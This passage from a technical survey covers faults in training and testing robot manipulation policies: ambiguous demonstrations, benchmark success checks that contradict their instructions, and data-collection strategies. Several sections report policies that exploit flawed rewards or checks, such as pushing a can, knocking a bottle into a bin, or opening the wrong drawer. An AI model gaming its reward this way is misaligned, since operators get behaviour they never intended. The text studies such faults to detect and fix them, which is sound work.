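In imitation learning, specification problems are hard to separate from data problems, because the demonstrations are both the specification and the training data. Suppose the green ball lies to the left of the red ones in every demonstration, and the trained policy picks up whichever ball is furthest left. The demonstrations fit "fetch the green ball" and "fetch the leftmost ball" equally well.

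One way to classify the fault is to take the expert as the standard, as Espinosa-Dice and colleagues do when they define the aim as matching the expert's performance. The operator would have picked up the green ball wherever it lay, so the fault is a data problem, and the developer lacks recordings of other arrangements. Because the expert defines correct behaviour under this standard, the demonstrations themselves cannot be wrong.

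Another way to view the fault is that more recordings of the same kind would not fix it, because the green ball would still be on the left in all of them. On this view, the recordings specify the wrong task, or at least fail to specify the right one.

A developer can also compare the recordings with a written statement of the task. If the statement is "the green ball ends up in the basket", the task is correct but the recordings do not convey it, so the data is at fault. This rule is the most useful of the three because the developer can use it to identify what to change. However, it requires a written statement, and it does not help with anything the statement leaves out, such as how gently the arm should release the ball.

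A biased check can also corrupt training data if it is used to select the training runs. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) simulated a robot that judged its own success from joint readings alone, without seeing where the object ended up. The robot marked some failed runs as successes.

### Descriptions that disagree

In one run, a robot had to pour ice from a cup into a sink. It poured the ice, hesitated for a few seconds with the cup above the table, then put the cup down and tipped it over. Two of the three observers from Kress-Gazit's team called the run a failure, and the third called it a success. "Pour the ice into the sink" leaves open what should happen to the cup, so retraining could not have settled the disagreement. The team recommends a fuller criterion, which requires the robot to pour out all the ice and return the cup to the table without tipping it over.

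In simulated benchmarks, the gaps can be harder to notice because a program scores the results. In *Faster and Better?*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied methods that speed up a VLA by approximating some of its computation. On some tasks, the accelerated policies scored higher than the originals. Chen and colleagues traced such suspicious cases and found 22 bugs in seven benchmarks, including several tasks whose descriptions contradict each other.

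| Task | Instruction | Demonstrations | Success check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place Shoe | Put the shoe on the mat | The shoe's toe points left | The toe must point left |
| Handover Block | Grab the red block with the left arm | The left arm passes the block to the right arm, which puts it on a pad | The block must be on the pad, with the right gripper open |
| Select Painting | Grasp a painting | The robot presses a button | Pressing the button passes |
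| Turn On The Stove | Turn on the stove | Not part of the conflict | The stove must be off |

On the shoe task, the original policy sometimes left the shoe on the mat with its toe pointing right, which the check counted as a failure. When Chen and colleagues accepted both directions, the original policy's success rate rose from 65% to 74%, and an accelerated version's rose from 68% to 69%. A developer who trusted the old check might have collected more demonstrations of left-facing shoes to fix behaviour that already satisfied the instruction.

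### Rewards that a policy earns in unintended ways

A policy that learns by trial and error can earn rewards in ways its designer never considered. Popov and colleagues encountered this in 2017, when they trained their simulated arm on the full task of picking up one Lego brick and stacking it on another. The arm learned nothing when they rewarded only the finished stack, so at each step they also gave it a reward of 0.125 for reaching the brick and 0.25 for holding it at least 3 centimetres above the table, compared with 1 for a finished stack.

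During reward design for a brick-stacking task, a robot arm sometimes learned a grip unsuitable for stacking. In another case, it flipped the brick over because the software calculated the grasp reward from the wrong point on the brick. Sometimes the arm held the brick but did not stack it, because it would have lost the grasp reward before the stacking reward began.

The reward may still have favoured stacking, even though the arm did not let go of the brick. With the values above, holding a brick for 100 steps earns 25, while having it stacked for 100 steps earns 100. The arm kept its grip because the first move towards letting go reduced its reward. A test that starts with one brick just above the other would show this problem directly, even while the average reward was still rising. The final policies stacked the bricks from 95.5% of 1,000 random starts.

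#### Pushing instead of grasping

Rewarding only the outcome avoids such intermediate rewards, but doesn't specify how the policy should complete the task. In *SimpleVLA-RL*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained the VLA OpenVLA-OFT in simulation with a reward of 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise. To encourage new behaviour, they made its choice of actions more random and removed the usual penalty for departing from its starting behaviour. Its average success rate on the LIBERO tasks rose from 91.0% to 99.1%.

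One task in another simulator required the robot to put a can beside a pot. In every demonstration, the robot grasped the can, carried it over and set it down. After reinforcement learning, the policy pushed the can across the table. The researchers call this "pushcut" and present it as a useful discovery.

Whether pushing a can towards a pot is a specification problem depends on what the user needs. Pushing a sealed can across an empty table is quick and harmless, but an open can might spill, and the robot might sweep along a cup in its path. A behavioural test could place a cup between the can and the pot and require it to stay upright. If the policy knocked the cup over, the developer would know that the reward lacked such a condition.

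Chen and colleagues describe a clearer case. The instruction was to pick up a bottle and drop it into a bin. An accelerated policy knocked the bottle off the table without grasping it, and the run counted as a success because the bottle rolled into the region that the check accepted. When the researchers also required the gripper to be above the bin shortly before the bottle fell, the accelerated policy's success rate fell from 28% to 22%, while the original policy's stayed at 24%.

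#### A reward model that overlooks which drawer

Learned reward models can cause a similar problem while the success rate goes up. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a reward model called Robometer. They then repeated the training, changing only the reward, which now came from the simulator's record of whether the right drawer had opened. Any difference between the two policies therefore came from the reward.

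| Reward used in training | Simulation: right drawer | Simulation: wrong drawer instead | Real arm: right drawer | Real arm: wrong drawer instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Robometer could barely distinguish successes from failures involving the wrong drawer, although the success rate and its overall accuracy both looked good. When Luo and colleagues compared a random success with a random failure, Robometer gave the success the higher score 85% of the time. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, that figure fell to 54%, little better than guessing. The overall figure hid this weakness because most failures achieved almost nothing and were easy to recognise.

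The mathematics of reinforcement learning explains why both outcomes grew. Suppose training maximises the reward r, minus a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting policy. The best policy then produces each run τ with probability

p(τ) ∝ p₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β)

where p₀ is the run's probability under the starting policy. If the penalty is strong, a type of outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward exceeds the average over all runs. On the starting policy's runs, Robometer gave an average of 0.64 to the right drawer, 0.61 to the wrong drawer and 0.32 overall, which implies about 0.18 for the remaining failures. If every run earned the average for its type and β were 1, the right drawer would rise from 17% to 23% of runs and the wrong drawer from 14% to 18%. Both would grow at the expense of the other failures.

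A developer can do this comparison before training by running the starting policy, labelling the outcomes by hand or from the simulator's state, and checking whether the unwanted outcome scores higher than the runs it could replace. In the *CriticHack* studies, this took 120 to 512 runs, compared with 5,040 for one training run. The prediction was right in all nine studies, and Luo and colleagues made seven of the predictions before training. However, the studies cover only two tasks, and a developer can only label an unwanted outcome they have thought of.

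Lowering the intensity of training only slowed the growth of wrong-drawer runs, so the reward had to change. After each simulated run, Luo and colleagues returned every object that the instruction did not name to its starting position, rendered the images again and scored them with Robometer. Opening the wrong drawer then earned no extra reward. Policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of runs on the real arm and the right one in 18.3%.

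*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) addresses a related fault, in which vision-language models signal success too early. Before training, its method rewords the instruction until the model evaluates a small set of demonstrations more accurately.

### Replacing the reward with tests

Popov's reward had to both define success and guide the arm towards it. *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (Yu, Wu and Ke, AAAI 2026) separates these roles using two kinds of test. A pass-fail test returns 1 or 0 for a whole run, while an indicative test returns a number, such as the robot's speed. The aim is a policy whose runs pass every pass-fail test, and the indicative tests only help guide learning towards that aim.

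The algorithm repeatedly compares two runs and decides which is closer to passing everything:

1. If both runs pass all the tests, they tie.
2. Otherwise, the run that passes more tests wins.
3. If the numbers are equal, the algorithm goes through the pass-fail tests from hardest to easiest, judged by past pass rates. The first test that only one run passes decides.
4. If that doesn't separate them, it compares the indicative results, starting with the measure that training has improved least.
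5. If those are equal too, the runs tie.

A neural network learns from these comparisons to combine the indicative results into one score per run. A second network divides that score into rewards for individual steps, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on these rewards.

The developer no longer has to choose weights, but the order in which tests are compared still sets priorities. Suppose the ball task has two pass-fail tests, "ball in the basket" and "no collision". One run delivers the ball but hits the basket, and another misses the ball without hitting anything, so each passes one test. If policies have passed the delivery test less often so far, the run with the collision ranks higher, even if the developer would prefer the other.

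Yu and colleagues prove that, under one assumption, training with maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards varied actions as well as a high score, produces a policy at least as close to always passing as the one it started from. The assumption is that a run never scores lower than another run that is further from the set of runs that pass everything. Nobody can measure the distance to that set during training, so the algorithm uses the five rules instead. The theorem does not establish that those rules rank runs correctly.

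The experiments used simulated bodies that stand, walk and run. Yu and colleagues built the tests from the same measurements that the simulator's hand-written rewards use. On the four tasks they plot, with ten training runs each, the test-driven policies matched or beat policies trained on those rewards, but improved more slowly at first.

The clearest difference came in a running task with targets for speed, height and an upright torso. The hand-written reward gave height three times the weight of uprightness, yet the policy trained on it stayed upright but ran below the target height. The test-driven policy ran equally fast and met both posture targets, but its posture and speed were less steady. With PPO, another common training algorithm, the method performed about as well as the hand-written rewards on several tasks and much worse on others.

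### When the test is wrong

The main objection to relying on tests is that they are specifications too. A developer who forgets a condition when writing the reward will probably forget it when writing the test.

Success checks often fail to match the task instruction, even in widely used benchmarks. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited the checks of 142 simulated tasks in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*. A language model read each instruction and the code of its check, and suggested situations in which the check's result would not match the instruction. It then built those situations in the simulator and ran the unchanged check on them. A separate vision-language model judged from the images, without seeing the code, whether the robot had done what the instruction required. The audit found 61 faults in 49 tasks, and two human reviewers confirmed every one.

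| Fault in the check | Example | Wrongly passes | Wrongly fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| It lacks a condition | The robot lifts a bottle but never shakes it as instructed | 17 | 0 |
| It adds a requirement | The robot picks up two bottles, but not at the centre of the table | 0 | 15 |
| It relies on an indirect signal | The software has told the gripper to open, but it still holds the object | 10 | 6 |
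| It accepts too large a region | A straw lying across the rim of a cup counts as inside | 10 | 0 |
| It decides too early | A stack of blocks passes while it is toppling | 3 | 0 |

Running a correct demonstration through the check would not have exposed most of these faults, because a scripted expert always finishes the task in the same way. A learned policy may stop halfway or finish differently from one run to the next.

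Song and colleagues repaired the checks and rescored the same runs. At most 9.1% of any policy's verdicts changed, and the ranking of the policies stayed the same on all three benchmarks. But developers who use tests to find faults look at individual tasks, where the changes could be much larger. On a task that required pressing a bell, X-VLA's success rate fell from 95% to 20% and π0.5's fell to zero, because the gripper had stopped above the bell without touching it. LingBot-VA kept all its successes.

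One reply to the objection is to have different people write the criteria and grade the runs, as Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend, and not to tell the grader which policy is running. Song and colleagues applied the same idea when they withheld the code from their reviewer, so that its judgement could not follow the logic of the check. Separating the roles helps less when both people make the same assumption, for instance that a shoe should face left.

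Watching recordings catches some of these errors, but takes time. On one simulator, Chen and colleagues found that recording video increased the time per run from 86.4 to 160.4 seconds. Instead, they plotted the paths of the object and the gripper together with the region that the check accepts, and watched videos only where a plot looked wrong. The bottle that rolled into the bin is easy to spot in such a plot, because the gripper is nowhere near the bin when the bottle falls.

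Neither method settles which description of the task is right. Song and colleagues treat the instruction as authoritative, so they add to the check any condition it requires and remove any it doesn't mention. Under that rule, a robot would pass the Handover Block task as soon as its left arm held the block, although the demonstrations suggest the designers wanted the block on the pad. Someone has to ask what the user needs the robot to achieve, and base the instruction, the demonstrations and the test on the answer. The Given-When-Then format helps because a user who can't read code can still object to a line of the test.

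Once it is clear what the task requires, the developer can test the check. Song and colleagues kept the situations that had exposed the 61 faults as regression tests for the repaired checks, and confirmed that 1,233 expert runs still passed. For the ball task, a few recordings would be enough: some clean deliveries by different routes, a ball still in the gripper above the basket, and a red ball in the basket.

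## Data problems that behavioural tests reveal, and how they are fixed

If a robot fails a test and the developer has found no fault in the equipment, the task description or the pass criterion, the problem is often in the demonstrations. Recording more of them at random is a slow way to fix it, because the right change depends on what is wrong with the existing ones. How the robot fails is the first clue to what that is.

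| Fault in the demonstrations | What the robot does in tests | What the developer changes |
|---|---|---|
| They leave out a situation | It succeeds from most starting placements and fails repeatedly from a few | Records demonstrations from the failing placements |
| They contain idle frames | It never starts, or it pauses and never resumes | Cuts the idle frames and retrains |
| Operators did the task in different ways | It hesitates, changes plan halfway or ends up between two grasps | Settles on one method and removes recordings that depart from it |
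| They contain no recoveries | It makes one mistake and carries on with an empty gripper | Records corrections from the states in which runs go wrong |
| The cameras do not show the object at the decisive moment | It keeps failing at the same step, even after more demonstrations | Moves or adds a camera and records again |

A gap in the training data and a limited camera view can produce the same failure. In the ball task, the hardest of the ten placements put the green ball 60 millimetres from the nearest ball position in the smallest training set, while the easiest put it 9 millimetres away. At the hardest placement, part of the ball also lay outside the front camera's view. With only ten placements, Cowling could not separate the two explanations.

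The effect of inconsistent demonstrations depends on the policy. Suppose the operator grasped the ball from the front in half the recordings and from the side in the rest. ACT tends towards the average of the two motions, so its gripper may arrive at an angle that nobody demonstrated. Diffusion Policy samples one of the two motions, but it may switch to the other at the next chunk of actions, when the arm is already halfway to the ball.

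### The arm that never started

In Cowling's comparison of four policy families, the most common failure was that the arm never left its rest position. This happened in 96% of rollouts by Diffusion Policy trained on full recordings, 47% of SmolVLA's rollouts, and none of ACT's or π0.5's.

The recordings began before the operator moved the leader arm. In those opening frames the arm is at rest and the correct action is to stay there, so a policy can learn to keep a resting arm still. When this happens on the robot, the arm doesn't move, the cameras and joint sensors give the same readings, and the policy predicts the same action again. Cowling compares this to a known fault in self-driving policies, which may fail to drive off if stopped cars in the training data mostly stay stopped.

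Held-out demonstrations cannot contain this freezing failure, because the operator always moved eventually. A frozen policy gets a perfect score on the idle frames at the start of those demonstrations. This helps explain why the policy with the lowest held-out error in the study performed worst on the robot.

To test the explanation, Cowling cut the idle frames from the start of every recording and retrained Diffusion Policy. Four models trained on the full recordings had succeeded in 2 of 40 rollouts. Their counterparts, trained on the same demonstrations with the same random seeds but without the idle frames, succeeded in 34 of 70. Across all the policies trained on trimmed recordings, the arm failed to start in only 9% of rollouts. The held-out scores got slightly worse, so a developer who relied on them might have rejected the change.

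Lighting also played a part. The operator had recorded the demonstrations at about 500 lux, but the tests took place in ordinary room light of 117 to 394 lux. When Cowling ran the untrimmed Diffusion Policy checkpoints in brighter light, the arm started in 16 of 50 rollouts, compared with 2 of 50 in dim light. A developer who changed only the lighting might have stopped there, even though the arm still failed to start in 34 of 50 rollouts.

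The same idle frames did no visible harm to ACT or π0.5. One possible reason is the length of the action chunks. If the operator waits three seconds before moving, a 24-step chunk that begins in the first two seconds contains no movement, whereas a 100-step ACT chunk that begins in the same period includes the start of the reach. But chunk length can't fully explain the difference, because SmolVLA and π0.5 both execute 50 steps at a time and only SmolVLA got stuck.

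Policies trained on identical data can behave differently. Four SmolVLA models trained on the same 200 demonstrations with different random seeds started in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten rollouts. A developer who trained only the last one would not have discovered that the others often failed to start.

Cowling recommends counting rollouts that never start as a separate category of failure. Cowling also proposes a check for this fault that does not require moving the arm, but has not yet tried it. The developer gives the policy the opening frames of held-out demonstrations and checks whether its predicted actions would move the arm within a second.

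### A development loop on a factory floor

Trimming fixed one fault in a finished dataset, but in a longer project developers alternate between testing the policy and adding data. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes such a project at a Siemens factory in Erlangen, Germany. Two robot arms had to take a transparent bag from a pile and fit it into the space beside the main product in a cardboard box. The bag contained a manual and a connector cable, and nothing could stick up above the product because the box had to close flat.

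The team began in a mock-up of the work cell, where it recorded about 900 episodes and worked out how the robot should do the job. People shake such a bag to settle its contents at the bottom, and curl it to fit the gap. The team dropped both movements because operators could not perform them consistently by remote control. Shaking is also hard for a policy without memory, because one shake looks much like the next. Instead, one arm lifted the bag, let gravity settle the contents, and put the bag in the box. The other arm pushed in anything that stuck out and pressed the bag flat. Once operators had a method they could repeat, they recorded episodes faster and made far fewer errors.

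The team then had about two weeks on the factory floor. It started with an easier version of the task and removed the restrictions over three rounds. After each round, it fine-tuned π0.5 on all the data collected so far.

| Data | Conditions | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | Fewer bags in the bin, contents already settled at one end, every bag within safe reach | 693 |
| Round 2 | As in round 1, but the robot has to reposition some bags before grasping them | 199 |
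| Round 3 | Dense piles, contents scrambled, no restrictions | 1,401 |
| Recovery data, recorded between rounds | Failed grasps, several bags picked up at once, poorly placed bags | 242 |

These 2,535 episodes total about ten hours of recordings. Before each new round, the policy had to succeed in at least 70% of test runs. The team also watched every recording and removed the faulty ones, which made up less than 5%. Starting with easy conditions made the tests easier to interpret, because clutter and awkward bag positions were unlikely to explain a failure in round 1. The team could then look at the basic movements.

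In the final evaluation, the robot emptied bins of 30 randomly placed bags and had a minute for each attempt. The team classified the failures in two trials without restrictions, and some runs had more than one failure.

| What went wrong | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Some of the bag's contents stayed on top of the product | 65% |
| The robot picked up more than one bag | 23% |
| The bag was not fully in the box | 15% |
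| The grasp was poor or missed | 15% |

The success rate was lower than the team expected, but Zhu and colleagues do not report it. The smaller percentages are consistent with as few as 13 failures per trial, so those categories may be based on only a few runs.

Zhu and colleagues found that a large proportion of the failures came from cameras with a poor view of the objects. A small part could lie hidden under the manual, and the wrist camera viewed the gap in the box from a steep angle, with much of it blocked. Another round of similar demonstrations might not have helped, because it would have had the same blind spots. The team suggests using the second arm's wrist camera for an extra view. If an operator had tried the task using only the policy's camera images, they might have found the problem before the team recorded 1,401 episodes.

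The starting points in the recovery data may not have matched the failures that the policy reached by itself, because operators steered the robot into a failure and then recorded the way out. Zhu and colleagues would now let the policy run and have an operator take over when it goes wrong.

Staged failures can still be useful. In *mimic-one*, Nava, Montesinos and colleagues (2025) trained a robotic hand to put loaves of bread in a box, listed its common failures, recreated them by positioning the hand and the bread, and recorded corrections. The final policy succeeded in 93.3% of runs, including 26.6% of all runs in which the hand made a mistake and recovered. The researchers also trained five versions that each lacked one element of their method, such as the corrections or a second person's removal of erratic recordings. These versions scored between 5.0% and 56.7%.

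### Corrections during the policy's own runs

In *I3L*, Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026) built a system that lets an operator take over from the policy mid-run. The operator holds a pair of small leader arms whose motors follow the policy's commands, so the arms already match the robot's posture when it gets into trouble. The operator takes control by touching a grip and returns it to the policy by letting go. Each supervised run therefore serves as both a test and a source of training data.

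After 25 such runs, the researchers retrain the policy on the original demonstrations and all corrections so far, then repeat the process with the new policy. They use HG-DAgger, a version of DAgger in which a person decides when to intervene. It trains only on the parts of a run when the person was in control.

Ai and colleagues compared four rounds of corrections with the same number of additional demonstrations on eight tasks. The starting policies succeeded 25.6% of the time on average. Adding 100 ordinary demonstrations raised this to 58.3%, while adding 100 runs with corrections raised it to 93.9%. On one simulated task, opening a fridge and picking up a radio, the extra demonstrations lowered success from 39.6% to 30.4%, while the corrections raised it to 90.0%.

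Correcting the policy in a single batch gave most of the benefit of correcting it in rounds. On the two simulated tasks, 100 corrected runs of the unchanged starting policy gave success rates of 89.2% and 80.0%, while four rounds of 25 gave 92.8% and 90.0%. The 10-point gain on the second task is uncertain because repeated evaluations of the single-batch approach varied widely, with a standard deviation of 14.8 points.

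After four rounds, success at picking up and placing strawberries was 92.8% when the researchers left the policy's own actions out of the training data, but only 10.8% when they trained on complete runs. The policy trained on complete runs probably learned to repeat the mistakes that had made the operator step in. On the fridge task, the difference was only two percentage points.

The interventions also showed which problems remained. In a task of packing books into a basket, by the fourth round operators needed to help the robot much less with picking up books, but they still often had to help it lift the basket. Lifting requires both grippers to line up with the handles while the robot's base and torso are moving. A developer could use this record to decide what to investigate next, even without separate tests.

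### Choosing where the next runs start

An operator who only waits for mistakes has less and less to correct as the policy improves. *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a policy that succeeded 86% of the time, with 95% of its failures in a quarter of the starting placements. If the starts were evenly spread, it failed about half the time in that quarter and about 1% of the time elsewhere. An operator who spread 50 new starts evenly would put 37 or 38 of them where the policy had almost nothing left to learn.

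The researchers therefore use the latest test results to choose the placements:

1. They run the policy from a fresh set of placements, usually 50, without helping it.
2. They add the placements that failed to the list for the next round, beginning with those where the run went wrong earliest. A cap on their number leaves space for other placements.
3. They fill the remaining places one at a time, always choosing the point farthest from every placement already used, to look for failures that the tests missed.
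4. An operator supervises a run from each placement and takes over when the policy goes wrong.

After a serious mistake, the operator also puts the objects back and demonstrates the whole task from the same start. If the robot drops a nut on the way to its peg, the correction only shows how to pick it up again, while the full demonstration shows how to carry it without dropping it. This extra demonstration counts towards the round's budget, so the method can't gain by using more episodes.

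With the same number of supervised episodes, this approach did better than evenly spread placements in three real tasks and two simulated ones. The real tests comprised 2,550 episodes, and the people running them did not know which policy they were testing. The full system's success rate in the final round was 10 to 34 percentage points higher than HG-DAgger's. It also used a learned value function to choose among the policy's possible actions, so only part of that gain comes from the choice of placements.

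Repeating every failed placement can waste effort if several failures have the same cause. *DISEIL* (Khanal, Kumar A V and Rana, 2026) groups failures before asking for a demonstration. It finds the moment when the policy became unreliable and describes it by the object's position and angle, the gripper's distance from the object, and how far the run had progressed. Failures with similar descriptions form a group, and the next demonstration addresses one of the largest groups. Language models write the request, and a program checks that the robot can reach the proposed starting position.

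With 20 added demonstrations, the method had the highest average success rate in ten simulated settings, with one tie. Its lead over the best alternative averaged 2.8 percentage points. The alternatives also requested demonstrations when the policy performed poorly, so this small lead measures the benefit of choosing carefully among failures rather than the benefit of using failures at all.

*RoboLineage* (2026) compares its system with random collection. In this system, AI agents review each rollout, record the stage at which it failed, and recommend what to demonstrate next. They identified the failed stage correctly in 88% of 500 rollouts, compared with 58% when the model was given only the video. The improvement came from taking snapshots during the run and examining its end more closely.

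The researchers tested the recommendations on stacking cubes and opening a drawer. In each of three rounds, they ran the current policy 30 times and added 30 demonstrations. They repeated the whole process three times for each way of choosing the demonstrations.

| How they chose the demonstrations | Stacking: final success | Drawer: final success |
|---|---|---|
| No added demonstrations | 25.0% | 26.7% |
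| At random | 36.7% | 37.8% |
| By counting the stages at which recent runs failed | 66.7% | 62.2% |
| By the agents, without records of earlier rounds | 70.0% | 66.7% |
| By the agents, with those records | 83.3% | 78.9% |
| By a human expert | 86.7% | 81.1% |

Counting failures by stage accounted for well over half of the improvement over random collection. Records of earlier rounds added another 12 to 13 points. In the stacking task, the agents first requested demonstrations of grasps in places the data did not cover. In later rounds they requested demonstrations of centring the cube before release, then letting go after a limited pause. Each request targeted the most common failure at the time, which changed as earlier failures became rarer.

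### Tracing failures to particular demonstrations

These methods identify where a policy fails, but not which existing recordings contributed to the failure. Removing each demonstration in turn and retraining would answer that question, at the cost of hundreds of training runs. Data attribution estimates the answer from far fewer. It gives each demonstration k a weight wₖ, where 1 means full use in training and 0 means removal, and approximates the effect of small changes as

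performance(w) ≈ performance(all weights 1) + Σ Iₖ(wₖ − 1)

Here Iₖ is the rate at which measured performance changes with the weight of demonstration k. If higher values mean better performance, a negative Iₖ means that the policy would probably improve with less weight on that demonstration.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) presents CUPID, which uses the successes and failures of a policy's rollouts to score the demonstrations it was trained on. It does this with influence functions, which use gradients to estimate how a trained network would change if one training example counted slightly more. A demonstration scores well if it made the actions in successful runs more likely, and badly if it made the actions in failed runs more likely. If the arm often knocks the green ball away before grasping it, CUPID could identify the demonstrations in which the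 operator brushed against the ball, even if all of those demonstrations succeeded.

Agia applied the method to datasets of mixed quality, to data containing both fragile and robust strategies, and to demonstrations with misleading correlations, in experiments that included real robots. *GUILD* (Dass, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites CUPID among the evidence that a carefully selected dataset can outperform a much larger unfiltered one. But attribution can only rank existing recordings. If no operator demonstrated a second attempt at a grasp, attribution cannot trace the policy's failure to try again to any recording.

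### Predicting which new data will help

Some weaknesses barely respond to more data, so a developer who has tested lighting, camera position and table height separately may be wrong to spend the whole budget on whichever has the lowest score. *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves* (Zha, Badithela and colleagues, 2025) estimates how quickly each kind of demonstration improves the policy.

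They remove the demonstrations that vary one factor, such as lighting, and add them back in steps. At each step they train a policy and measure its success in the conditions where the robot will work. They then fit the curve

success = 1 − a · Nᵇ

where N is the total number of demonstrations in training, a is positive and b is negative. Extending the curve gives the expected success rate after more demonstrations of that kind.

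Suppose a policy trained on 100 demonstrations succeeds 60% of the time. Trained without the 20 that vary the camera position, it succeeds 40% of the time, and without the 20 that vary the lighting, 58%. Fitting the curve through these points predicts that 20 more camera demonstrations would raise success to about 71%, and 20 more lighting demonstrations to about 62%. The developer should therefore collect more demonstrations that vary the camera position. The researchers use at least four points per curve, and usually combine factors in pairs to train fewer policies.

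The table shows average success on five simulated tasks, with roughly 4,000 trials for each policy.

| How they divided the new demonstrations | 20 added | 100 added |
|---|---|---|
| By scaling curves | 54.9% | 66.9% |
| All to the factor with the lowest success | 50.8% | 58.5% |
| Equally among the factors | 48.1% | 55.4% |

On one peg-insertion task, the success rate was 28.1% whether all 100 demonstrations went to the weakest factor or were divided equally among the factors. Using scaling curves to divide them gave 45.3%. On real robots, the method's advantage reached 26 percentage points, but each policy had about 15 trials, so a difference of that size on one task could be partly luck.

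Zha and colleagues also tried a version that needs no rollouts. It compares the network's internal representation of starting images from the target conditions with its representation of the training images, and treats similarity as a sign of likely success. In simulation, this worked about as well as the version with rollouts. It suits changes in appearance, such as a new table surface, but starting images alone would not reveal that an arm stops moving or drops an object.

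Both versions require the developer to list the factors in advance. Dass and colleagues consider a robot that has to work in a home where operators can record only a few demonstrations, though they can record more elsewhere. Their method, GUILD, has a vision-language model propose related tasks, such as putting a towel in a toaster oven as preparation for putting one in a drawer. Operators record a few demonstrations of each. Data attribution then estimates which task would help most, and operators record another batch of demonstrations of that task before the estimates are updated. From time to time, the vision-language model proposes new tasks based on how the tasks have ranked so far.

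In simulation, GUILD matched or beat every alternative given the same number of demonstrations, including scaling curves and the average of eight roboticists who planned their own data collection. On four real tasks, it improved average performance by about 25% compared with dividing the demonstrations evenly among the model's proposals. It also did better on average than two experts with four to five years' experience.

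However, GUILD decides what to collect using the policy's loss on a few demonstrations from the target setting rather than rollouts, and held-out loss can predict success on the robot poorly. Dass and colleagues checked whether datasets with better scores produced more successful policies. On two of three simulated tasks, better-scoring datasets did, with rank correlations of 0.75 and 0.78. On the third, the correlation was −0.23, although the policies there differed little in success. GUILD can find relevant demonstrations, but a developer would still need rollouts to discover a problem like the frozen arm.

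### Equal numbers of demonstrations and equal effort

Few studies compare test-guided data collection with unguided collection that took the same amount of work. The Siemens project had no comparison group, so nobody knows how the policy would have done if the team had spent its two weeks recording ordinary demonstrations. Most of the controlled studies match only the number of demonstrations and don't count the work of finding the failures.

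The *RoboLineage* experiment used 90 diagnostic rollouts in addition to 90 new demonstrations. A team collecting at random could have skipped the rollouts and recorded more demonstrations instead. Random collection raised stacking success by about 12 points per 90 demonstrations, so another 90 at the same rate would have brought it to roughly 48%, still far below 83.3%. The conclusion probably still holds, though this calculation is rough.

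The case is weaker for scaling curves. With five factors, the less demanding version of the method needs 12 trained policies. Testing each one 15 times on a real robot would take 180 rollouts, which is a lot of work to decide how to use 20 demonstrations. The version based on image similarity avoids the rollouts but still requires training the policies.

For corrections, the comparison is closer to equal effort, because a supervised run probably takes about as long as a demonstration of the same task. Ai and colleagues found that the time operators spent in control per run fell by 72% between the first and fourth rounds. But the operators still had to watch every run, and the researchers did not measure their total time. Four rounds also require training the policy three more times than a single batch does.

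Ankile and colleagues come closest to a direct test. They compared two ways of choosing placements, with the same number of supervised episodes for each, and both procedures included evaluation rollouts. Their result supports returning to failed placements when a team already tests its policy regularly. It does not show whether a team with few demonstrations should start testing or just keep recording them.

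*EgoGuide* (2026) does compare total collection time, but for a different kind of guidance. It advises people on where to start as they record demonstrations without a robot. With 200 demonstrations of a pepper-sorting task, guidance raised the policy's success rate from 10% to 50%, and 100 guided demonstrations were enough to reach 50%. The advice added 4.3 seconds per recording, but guided collection still gave better results for the same total time. Because people record without a robot, this is better evidence for planning demonstrations carefully than for using a policy's failures to plan them.

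## How many trials a test needs and how often to run it

Test rollouts take up robot time, and usually operator time, that could be used to collect demonstrations, so developers want to run as few tests as they can. The number they need depends on what they are deciding. Ten rollouts can show that a policy almost never works, but they are too few to tell a good version from a slightly better one.

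### What a small count can establish

Suppose a checkpoint puts the ball in the basket in seven rollouts out of ten. Its true success rate, the share it would reach over a very large number of rollouts, could be far from 70%. A 95% confidence interval gives a plausible range. If a developer repeated the whole test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Cowling used the Wilson interval, which suits small counts. For a success share p̂ in n rollouts, its limits are

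(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. The table applies this to five tests that all had 70% successes.

| Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 40% to 89% |
| 14 of 20 | 48% to 85% |
| 28 of 40 | 55% to 82% |
| 70 of 100 | 60% to 78% |
| 280 of 400 | 65% to 74% |

Halving the width of the confidence interval on a policy's success rate takes roughly four times as many rollouts. A policy that succeeds in ten out of ten rollouts could still have a true success rate of 72%.

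The formula assumes that every rollout has the same chance of success. When a test uses ten fixed placements, some are easier than others, so the interval is slightly too wide for the average success rate over those ten. The interval doesn't apply to placements or lighting that the developer never tried.

When Cowling tested the same checkpoint twice on the same ten placements, the two totals differed by 2 successes on average, so a rise from 5 to 7 between one checkpoint and the next is very weak evidence of improvement.

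Comparing two policies is harder than measuring one, because both results are uncertain. In the pancake task, policy A succeeded in 15 of 18 runs and policy B in 11 of 17. Kress-Gazit and colleagues calculated an 11% probability that B was actually better, assuming every success rate was equally likely beforehand. With ten times as many runs and about the same percentages, there would be hardly any doubt that A was better. They therefore ask researchers to report the number of runs along with the percentage.

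A developer can estimate the necessary number before starting. If the true rates are p₁ and p₂, with average p̄, each policy needs about

n = (1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

rollouts. This gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The last column of the table allows 50 seconds for each rollout and reset on the ball task.

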